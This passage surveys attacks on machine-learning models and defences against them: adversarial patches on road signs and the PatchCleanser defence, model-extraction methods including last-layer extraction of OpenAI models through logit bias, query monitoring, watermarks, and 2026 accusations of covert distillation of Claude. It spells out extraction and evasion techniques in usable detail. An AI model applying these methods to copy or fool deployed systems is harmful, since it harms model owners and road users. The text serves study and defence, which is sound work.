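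Attackers have fewer crude alternatives to a patch when they want to evade surveillance. A banned visitor who has to get past both a camera and a guard would attract attention by knocking over the camera or wearing a mask. A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector might not make the guard suspicious, since people often wear shirts with strange patterns. But the shirt has to work in nearly every frame, so the low success rates in reconstructed street scenes are a limitation here too.

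An attacker also cannot make a sign appear by knocking one over. A false stop sign could cause a car to brake on a fast road, and a car that remembers signs needs to be fooled only briefly. But an attacker could also print an ordinary picture of a stop sign. An optimised patch is better only if people must not recognise it as a sign, for instance because the attacker wants to leave it beside a busy road. Calculations about how long a car remembers a sign support this reply more than the others, but it has not been tested on commercial cars.

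### Double masking

A defender can also try to remove the patch from the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a certified defence that does this without knowing where the patch is. The defence works with any image classifier, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence.

The defence covers part of the image with a blank square, the mask, and repeats this at a fixed set of positions. The positions are close enough together that at least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and the mask moves s pixels at a time, the mask has to be at least

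m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a standard 224-by-224 image, six positions in each direction require steps of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide. That makes 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the image.

The defence then classifies the image as follows:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks separately and records the 36 answers.
2. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
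3. If they disagree, it examines each answer that differs from the most common one. It keeps the mask that produced the answer and adds a second mask at each of the 36 positions. If all 36 new answers agree with the first, it returns that answer.
4. If no minority answer passes this check, it returns the most common one.

The guarantee applies to any image that the model classifies correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image of a stop sign, a mask that covers the patch hides everything the attacker changed, so the model must output "stop" wherever the second mask is placed.

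In the first round, at least one mask covers the patch, and the model outputs "stop" for that image. If all 36 outputs are the same, they must therefore be "stop". A wrong minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and produce "stop". If "stop" is in the minority, it will pass the second round, because once the first mask covers the patch, the model outputs "stop" under every second mask. The defence therefore uses the majority answer only when that answer is "stop".

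To find out how many images have this guarantee, a developer checks every pair of masks on labelled test images. With 36 masks, there are 666 distinct cases per image, including each mask on its own. The share of images that pass is the certified accuracy, which is a lower limit on accuracy under any permitted attack.

### What the guarantee costs

On ImageNet, the best version of PatchCleanser was 83.9% accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 84.8% for the same model without the defence. Its certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%. The best previous certified defence reached 26.0% and was 54.6% accurate on ordinary pictures.

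The larger drawback is the computation required. Even when the predictions for all the masks agree, the model has to classify the image 36 times, and a patch that causes disagreement adds more rounds. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per image. With fewer and larger masks they reduced this to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. A camera that produces 20 frames a second leaves 50 milliseconds for each frame. Newer processors, or several working in parallel, would help, and a car could check only some of its frames. *PatchCURE* (2023) extends double masking to a network's intermediate features, so the earlier layers do not have to run again for every mask.

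The defender also has to set the maximum patch size in advance. If the real patch is larger, the guarantee no longer holds, because there may be no mask that covers it completely. The defender can assume a larger patch, but larger masks hide more of the object. Preparing for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, four times the original area, lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 46.1%. At 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, it falls to 20.5%.

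Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In tests on 500 images, it was 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each. Eykholt's stop signs had several stickers, so a guarantee against one square would not cover them.

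PatchCleanser is still the standard of comparison. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends it to images with several labels, calls it the best certified defence for images with one label, and *CertMask* (2025) also treats it as the state of the art.

Its results on ImageNet do not carry over to road signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied the original method to two classifiers of German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The method certified only 1.7% of the test images for one classifier and 4.8% for the other, because the classifiers misread masked signs. This is plausible for signs that differ in a single digit, since a mask over the first digit of "30" or "80" hides the only difference between them.

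Training the classifiers to handle masks raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while the defended classifiers' accuracy on ordinary signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The better classifier was also 85.7% accurate on images with an actual adversarial patch. That patch targeted the undefended model, so an adaptive attacker might do better, but no attacker using a patch of the permitted size could push accuracy on those test images below 60.0%. All the patches were digital.

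The 60.0% figure covers only the test images. A car cannot run the same check on the sign in front of it, because the check requires the correct label and a clean image. *MRCert* (2026) tries to provide guarantees for images that may contain a patch when the system receives them.

Both PatchCleanser and the defence for German signs protect classifiers, which identify what is in a picture. The hiding attacks on commercial cars aimed to stop a detector from finding the sign at all. Many false-sign attacks cover the whole sign with a printed poster, and masking cannot recover the real sign because none of it is visible.

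## Model extraction: what counts as a copy and how one is obtained

Model extraction breaches a model's confidentiality even if every answer the model gives is correct. An attacker can copy some simple models exactly for a few cents, and can train a rough imitation of a large model using only ordinary queries. Exact copies of large networks are much harder to obtain, and the best-known attack on commercial language models recovered a single layer.

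### Three standards of copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that performs as well as the original without the cost of developing one, and would rather not copy the original's errors. An attacker doing reconnaissance is preparing another attack, such as finding images that the original gets wrong, so the copy has to reproduce the errors too.

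Let f be the victim, meaning the model under attack, and g the copy. For an input x with correct label y, the standards are:

| Standard | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Task accuracy | g(x) = y as often as possible |
| Fidelity | g(x) = f(x) as often as possible, including where f is wrong |
| Functional equivalence | g(x) = f(x) on every possible input |

Suppose a road-sign recogniser reads four out of five signs correctly, and an attacker has made two copies of it:

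| Sign | Victim | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Give way | Give way | Give way | Stop |
| Limit 30 | Limit 80 | Limit 80 | Limit 30 |
| Limit 50 | Limit 50 | Limit 50 | Limit 50 |
| No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |

All three models are 80% accurate. Copy A agrees with the victim on every sign, so its fidelity is 100%. Copy B correctly reads the sign the victim misreads but misreads a different one, so it agrees with the victim on only three signs and its fidelity is 60%. A copy that read all five signs correctly would be most useful to a thief, but its fidelity would be 80%.

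Full agreement on a test set does not establish functional equivalence, because the two models may still differ on other images. Functional equivalence is also the most an attacker can achieve from the model's answers alone. In many networks, doubling an artificial neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell which version the owner has.

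### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied online services that train models for customers and answer queries to them for a fee. Many of these models were logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs and convert it into a probability p. With d inputs, weights w₁ to w_d and a constant β,

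ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

The attacker chooses the inputs and the service reports p, which leaves d + 1 unknowns. Each query supplies one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others.

Take a loan model with two inputs, income and debt, each measured on some convenient scale. An attacker submits three applications:

| Income | Debt | Reported probability p | ln( p / (1 − p) ) |
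|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

The first application gives β = 0.5. Subtracting this from the other two results gives a weight of 2 for income and −1 for debt. The attacker can now calculate the model's answer to any application without paying for it. Applications at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not have worked because they lie on a straight line, which means the third equation follows from the first two.

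In local tests on models with two classes, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a model. The number does not depend on how much data the owner used for training. With more than two classes the equations are no longer linear, but a computer can solve them numerically. As a stand-in for a real victim, they trained a model to recognize handwritten digits on Amazon's service, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. At Amazon's prices this cost seven cents, and the copy gave the same answer as the original on every input they tested.

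A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of questions, does not produce such equations. But the service BigML reported a confidence score with each answer, and the score often differed between the tree's endpoints, so it could be used to identify the path an input had taken. By changing one feature of an input at a time and checking whether the score changed, the researchers mapped a credit-scoring tree with 26 endpoints exactly, using 1,150 queries.

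A copy can also expose the original model's training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of the 40 people in that data. An earlier method that queried the original directly would have needed about 800,000 queries.

### Training an imitation

An attacker can copy a large neural network by training a new model on its answers, without solving for its parameters. Rival developers can copy commercial language models in much the same way.

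Nicolas Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained a substitute for a network they could query but not inspect. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Papernot's group accepted a copy that agreed with the original on only about 80% of inputs, because that was enough to design images that fooled the original. *Knockoff Nets* (2019) aimed instead for copies that performed the task accurately, and trained them on the probabilities the original model returned.

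Jagielski and colleagues tried to copy an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their attacker used the public ImageNet pictures without their labels. With the victim model's predictions for about 130,000 of them, and the rest as unlabelled examples, the best copy was 64.5% accurate, compared with 84.2% for the victim. The same training with ImageNet's own labels gave 62.5%, so the victim's predictions were slightly better training labels than the official ones. The gap between copy and victim was smaller when the attacker obtained the victim's predictions for all 1.3 million pictures. The best copy's top five predictions then included the correct class 94.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the victim.

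On easier tasks, an attacker can copy a model with very few queries. A copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.0% accuracy after 250 queries and 93.3% after 4,000, while the victim scored 95.8%. However, this attacker had the large advantage of already holding all 50,000 of the victim's training images, though without their labels.

High fidelity was harder to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a Fashion-MNIST classifier using the victim's own training images and settings, and the copies agreed with the victim on 93.4% of test images. Training normally starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. When the researchers matched both to the victim's, agreement rose only to 93.7%, because the graphics processor's arithmetic still varied slightly between runs. On images of random noise, the copies agreed with the victim about 60% of the time without this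 matching and 66% with it.

The group's copies of a house-number classifier reached 97.6%, so 93% is not a general upper limit. But the 93% result suggests that training alone won't reliably reproduce a victim model's errors, even for an attacker who has everything except the parameters.

### Finding where a network bends

To get the same function, an attacker can work out the victim's weights directly. The usual target is a ReLU network, in which each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Here is a network with one input and one such neuron:

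f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 4) + 1

The output stays at 1 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for every unit of x. An attacker who finds the bend at 2 and measures the change in slope can write down 6 · max(0, x − 2) + 1. This copy has different weights from the original but gives the same output for every x.

Jagielski and colleagues extended this idea to networks with many inputs and one hidden layer of neurons:

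1. They move along a straight line through the space of possible inputs and look for bends in the output. Each bend is a point where one neuron switches on or off.
2. At each bend, they measure how much the slope changes in the direction of each input. The ratios between these changes give the neuron's weights, apart from an overall sign.
3. They use a few more queries to find out on which side of the bend the neuron is active, which settles the sign.
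4. They solve linear equations for the weights of the final layer.

Extracting a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy agreed with the victim on 9,998 of 10,000 test images. The attack requires the raw scores at very high precision and works only on networks with a single hidden layer, because in deeper networks the attacker has to determine which layer caused each bend, and small errors in the first layer grow in later ones.

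No method can do this efficiently for every network. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks give a non-zero output only in a tiny region of the input space, which the attacker may have to find by searching. With ordinary 8-bit pixels, a network with nine hidden neurons can require on the order of 256³ (about 17 million) queries, and the query count grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

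### The last layer of commercial language models

A language model's final layer converts h numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The hidden state may have a few thousand numbers and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens. Each score is a fixed weighted sum of the same h numbers, so the lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways.

A model with two hidden numbers, a and b, might give three tokens the scores a, b and a + b. Suppose one prompt produces the scores (1, 0, 1) and another produces (0, 1, 1). Every later list of scores is a combination of these two, as (2, 3, 5) is twice the first plus three times the second. Someone who saw only the scores could count two independent lists and conclude that the hidden state contains two numbers.

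Carlini, Paleka and colleagues applied this to real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). If W is the final layer's weight matrix and the columns of H are the hidden states for n prompts, the score lists form a matrix Q = W · H. The rank of Q, the number of independent columns, cannot exceed the hidden width h, and normally equals h once n is large enough. Rounding errors hide the exact rank, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in Q's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. They estimated a hidden width of 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, whose actual width is 2,048.

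OpenAI did not return the full list of scores. It reported log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but also let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers left the most likely token, R, alone and added a large bias B to four others, which pushed them into the top five. If z stands for an original score and y for a reported log-probability, then for each of the four tokens

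z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Repeating this with four new tokens at a time gave them the whole list, apart from a constant added to every score.

With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
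| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The recovered layer was W · G, where G is an h-by-h matrix that no attacker can fully determine from the scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains a refinement that leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown. Carlini and colleagues recovered none of the layers below, saw no obvious way to reach them, and saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the final layer. The result mattered because it was the first to extract precise information about the parameters of a deployed language model.

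OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 for less than $1,000 (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024).

Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces in response to the attack. A customer reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, that since 3 March the bias had still influenced which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the reported log-probabilities. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about 4 March 2024. OpenAI still offers the bias setting on some models, so a slower attack may still be possible. Carlini and colleagues also showed how to work out the scores by adjusting the biases and observing which token the model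 chooses. Their best version took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

### Parameter recovery in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed several reasons why nobody could recover a whole language model's weights. These models take words as input rather than arbitrary numbers, use components that existing attacks could not handle, output scores with limited precision, and are far larger than any network yet extracted. Researchers have since overcome some of these obstacles, mostly in small networks.

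Extraction methods for ReLU networks had reached 1.2 million parameters, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), but depth was still a problem. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) identified and fixed flaws that had stopped earlier attacks from recovering weights beyond the third hidden layer. Rounding errors remained the main limit on its complete attack.

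Language models consist largely of stacked transformer blocks, often dozens of them. Each block contains attention heads, which combine information from different words, and a small feed-forward network. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) showed how to recover a single attention head, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extended the theory to several heads and a simple one-layer transformer.

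In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered an entire transformer block with just over a million parameters (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*). The copy's output differed from the original's by less than 1%, even when the original used coarse 16-bit arithmetic. The attack needed fewer than one query for every two parameters, although each answer contained 256 numbers.

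The attacker in this experiment knew the block's design, could feed it any numbers and could read its output directly. A customer of a commercial model can only submit words, and the answer they receive has passed through every block. Zheng and colleagues also describe concurrent work that recovered several layers together, but that work used small artificial models and much higher precision than real services offer.

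A service that returns only the chosen label hides the slopes that these attacks measure, but the attacker can still search for the border where the label flips from, say, "3" to "8". In a ReLU network, this border consists of flat pieces that meet at bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can get similar information by tracing the border, but this takes many more queries.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used such borders to copy four small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. Each network had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. They recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies chose the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs. The test inputs were random noise, though, so these figures do not directly measure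 agreement on real pictures.

The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. At the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, these queries would cost more than $500,000 and $10 million respectively. Each network has only about 14,000 parameters, and training a new one would cost far less.

Faster computers would not remove this burden, because most of it comes from queries. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made a slow stage of the calculation several orders of magnitude faster and applied the method to a small network for images. An earlier paper by Ito's team, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), found a more basic obstacle in neurons that are almost always active. A single such neuron can block the attack until the attacker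 finds an input that switches it off, and these inputs become exponentially harder to find as networks get deeper. Later techniques can sometimes recover the neuron from its effect on the next layer.

### Rounding, noise and query monitoring

A service can try to reveal less in each answer. If the loan model rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the attacker would receive 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The same equations would then give weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49, instead of 2, −1 and 0.5. This copy would still decide nearly every application the same way as the original.

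Tramèr and colleagues found much the same. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation solving. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that received only labels. Some decision trees were better protected, because rounding gave different endpoints the same score. Removing the probabilities meant that attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the researchers could still copy simple models with over 99% agreement.

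Withholding detail is even less effective against an imitator. When Jagielski's group gave the attacker only the five highest probabilities out of 1,000, the copies were about as accurate as before. But the group's method of finding bends depends on tiny differences between scores, so it fails if the service rounds or hides the scores.

A service could instead add random noise to its answers. If it draws new noise for every answer, an attacker can send the same query 100 times and average the results, which cuts the typical error to a tenth. Reusing the same noise for repeated queries prevents this, but the attacker can then fit a model to many different inputs, and the errors partly cancel. Noise large enough to spoil the fit will usually make the answers less useful to paying customers too.

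Providers can try to identify attackers by monitoring queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes two earlier systems, PRADA, which looks for irregular patterns in a sequence of queries, and SEAT, which looks for suspicious accounts. Both work best when one account sends all of the attack queries and no others, so an attacker can make detection harder by spreading the queries over several accounts or mixing them with ordinary ones. An attacker who submits normal photographs may produce no unusual pattern, and Jagielski and colleagues note that their training-based attacks evade this kind of detection. Linking accounts would help, but Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling all customers' queries creates privacy risks.

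*Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a trap for attackers who choose each question based on earlier answers. The service steers them towards knowledge of little use to their copy, without affecting most ordinary users. An attacker with a fixed list of questions would be harder to steer.

### Watermarks and ownership tests

An owner who cannot prevent copying may still want to prove it afterwards. One kind of watermark is in effect a backdoor that the owner plants in their own model. The owner trains the model to give odd labels to some secret images, and later submits the same images to a suspected copy. With six images and ten classes, an unrelated model that gave each odd label one time in ten would match all six about once in a million trials. Six matches would be strong evidence of copying, provided the owner can prove that they chose the images beforehand. Otherwise, the owner could have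 searched for images on which the two models happen to agree.

This works well if someone has stolen the parameters. It is less reliable against an imitator. The imitator's queries probably include nothing like the secret images, so the copy may never learn the odd labels. The owner could instead give a few wrong answers to ordinary queries and check whether the suspected copy repeats those errors, but some honest customers would also receive wrong answers.

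The weakness that revealed the width of OpenAI's models can also be used to test ownership. Finlayson and colleagues report that a single full list of scores is enough to identify which known language model produced it, because each model's scores occupy their own limited space. Such a test could expose a rival secretly running stolen parameters. An imitation with a newly trained final layer would produce scores in a different space, so the test would presumably miss it.

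*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector* points out that ownership tests provide evidence only after an attack and do not detect one in progress. This evidence can help an owner in court, but it does not stop an attacker from using the copy in private.

### What a query limit can achieve

If customers can rely on a service's answers to label their own photographs, an attacker can collect those answers as training labels for a copy. Giving every photograph the same label would prevent this but make the service useless. The service also has no sure way to give useful answers only to customers, because an attacker may send identical photographs.

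The owner can control how many answers each person gets. A label chosen from k classes carries at most log₂ k bits of information. To recover N parameters of b bits each, when any combination of values is possible, an attacker therefore needs at least

N · b / log₂ k

queries. For 100 million 16-bit parameters and 1,000 classes, this comes to about 160 million. The true minimum is lower to the extent that the parameters are predictable or different settings produce the same function, but known attacks need far more queries than the formula requires. A limit of 10,000 queries per customer would make exact recovery of such a model impractical for anyone without a great many accounts.

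The same limit would not stop an attacker from recovering the loan model completely with three queries, or from making a 93.3% accurate copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier with 4,000. Lowering the limit would start to exclude honest customers. A limit or a higher price can still help against imitation by making the copy more expensive than collecting and labelling the data independently. Tramèr and colleagues note that a customer who wants more predictions than it takes to extract a model saves money by extracting it.

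### Using the copy to plan an evasion attack

An attacker who uses a copy as a surrogate can search for misleading images without querying the original again. The owner sees none of the failed attempts, and a query limit no longer restricts the search.

Inputs designed to fool a copy are more likely to fool the original when the copy is closer. Jagielski's group used nearly exact copies of small classifiers to make small changes to images, and every image that fooled a copy also fooled the original. But Papernot's group found that 80% agreement between copy and original can be enough, so an owner who has prevented exact extraction may still be exposed to evasion.

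A closer surrogate might also improve the printed patches that mostly failed on commercial cars. But copying a car's software from its outputs would be slow, because the attacker would have to show the camera one sign at a time and read the result from the dashboard, which displays only a label or nothing at all. A recogniser that a company offered online would be much easier to copy.

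## Distillation of commercial language models and whether it is an attack

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. In 2026, American companies and officials accused several Chinese developers of covertly distilling commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude. The training works the same way in both cases, so the dispute is mainly about how a developer obtains the outputs and who may use them.

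### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. A developer who can only send queries to the teacher usually works as follows:

1. They collect prompts that cover the skills they want, such as programming problems.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers. If they can, they also save its reasoning traces, the working that many models write out before they answer.
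3. They discard poor answers, for instance by running the code or having another model score the text.
4. They fine-tune the student on what is left.

Let x be a prompt, y₁ to y_T the tokens of the teacher's answer, and q the probability that the student gives to a token. Fine-tuning lowers

−[ log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log q(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}) ]

This is the same loss as in pretraining, with the teacher's words in place of text from the web.

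Developers who distil their own model have an advantage over customers who distil it, because they can read the probability of each possible next word. If the teacher's next word is "so" with probability 0.6 and "thus" with probability 0.4, the developer can train the student on both numbers. A customer typically receives only one of the words and would have to repeat the query many times to estimate the probabilities.

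A language model's answer can carry far more information than an image classifier's. A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most ten bits, while a 1,000-token reasoning trace with a perplexity of 2 carries about 1,000 bits. A trace also contains the intermediate steps, whereas a student model that receives only the final answer to a maths problem has to find the method by itself.

Developers can use each answer more than once. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

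The teacher can also score several answers that the student writes, and the developer then uses the scores for reinforcement learning. Because the student is trained on its own answers, what it can learn is not strictly limited by the quality of the teacher's own answers.

### What carries over to the student

The student model does not receive the teacher's weights. It has its own design and usually its own pretraining, and it resembles the teacher mainly on the kinds of prompts the developer collected. It may match the teacher's accuracy on some tasks, but it is far from functionally equivalent. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

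Some traits may carry over from teacher to student without anyone intending it. Clarke's group used lists of numbers to pass a habit of answering in German from one model to another, although the two were copies of the same model.

Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep protections such as those that stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons. This is plausible, because some protections, such as monitoring and account bans, are outside the model and leave no trace in its answers. A developer who collects programming solutions will also get few examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request. But the student's developer can add their own safeguards, and Anthropic gave no test results showing that the accused companies' models lacked them.

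How much a student model gains per query is harder to estimate. When Jagielski's group copied a CIFAR-10 classifier, additional queries helped much less after the first few hundred. For language models, the gain depends partly on how the developer uses the queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) separates the query budget, the total number of calls to the teacher, from the data budget, the number of different prompts. A developer with 10,000 calls can send 10,000 prompts once each, or send 1,000 prompts ten times each and keep the best answer to each prompt.

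How much a student improves also depends on how capable it is at the start. A student that already solves 80% of the test problems can gain at most 20 percentage points, however good the teacher is, so the number of exchanges with the teacher does not show how much the student improved. Because the starting point matters, *DistillGuard* (2026), a test of defences, uses a student that already follows instructions well, as a real developer probably would.

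### Anthropic's February disclosure

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought | Evidence specific to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions to suit censors | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
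| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses across accounts, and in some cases other companies had noticed the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used services that resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

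The totals average out to roughly 700 exchanges per account. A limit of 10,000 queries per customer could make exact recovery of a large network impractical, but it would not have affected the average account.

A single request may not look suspicious. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which many honest customers might want. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It also released a new model during MiniMax's campaign and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers might switch just as quickly, so coordination among accounts is better evidence.

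Outsiders cannot check the logs, and Anthropic is not neutral. It competes with the companies it accused and used the disclosure to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips. But OpenAI made similar accusations early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and Just Security describes similar findings by Google about its Gemini models.

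### Accusations and replies

The US government took up the accusations in July. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that the White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Kratsios linked this to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3.

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, answered that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness World Record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The timing counts against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but a developer could train most of a model beforehand and add Fable's answers in the last round of fine-tuning. Other researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence of distillation (Shen, 2026, *AI experts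 blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they call it the core of these companies' strategy. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data.

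The advisory's dates are not quite consistent. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 itself came out in early 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. As written, the list cannot show which teacher models contributed to the original R1.

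Days later, Anthropic gave much larger figures in a threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. It also attributed over 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, according to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026).

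Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) puts the number at nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. Forwarding a request is not distillation, because no student model is trained on the answer, but Anthropic says that Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If these claims are true, the practice also harmed Moonshot's customers. For example, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company had given Kimi internal code and working access credentials, which then went to Claude.

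Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on these accusations, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request made outside office hours. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (相, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded by calling distillation a common and neutral technique. The ministry also said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

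AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the US Commerce Department. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. A US official familiar with the talks said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

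The number of exchanges is not enough to determine how much distillation improved a model. If DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 300 million tokens, which is tiny for pretraining but plenty for fine-tuning. Only the companies could run the direct test, which is to train the same model with and without the distilled examples.

### Two students who deceive nobody

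Two other cases help test the arguments about whether distillation is an attack. DeepSeek's published terms for R1 explicitly allow others to train language models on its outputs, as 林 notes, so a developer who distils R1 has permission. Another developer might collect conversations that a teacher model's users have posted on public websites, without ever querying the teacher.

Anthropic and the US agencies object to fraudulent accounts, but neither of these developers needs them. This is a serious objection to the campaigns that Anthropic described. But because it is an objection to deception, it would apply equally to someone who used the accounts for another purpose, such as writing novels.

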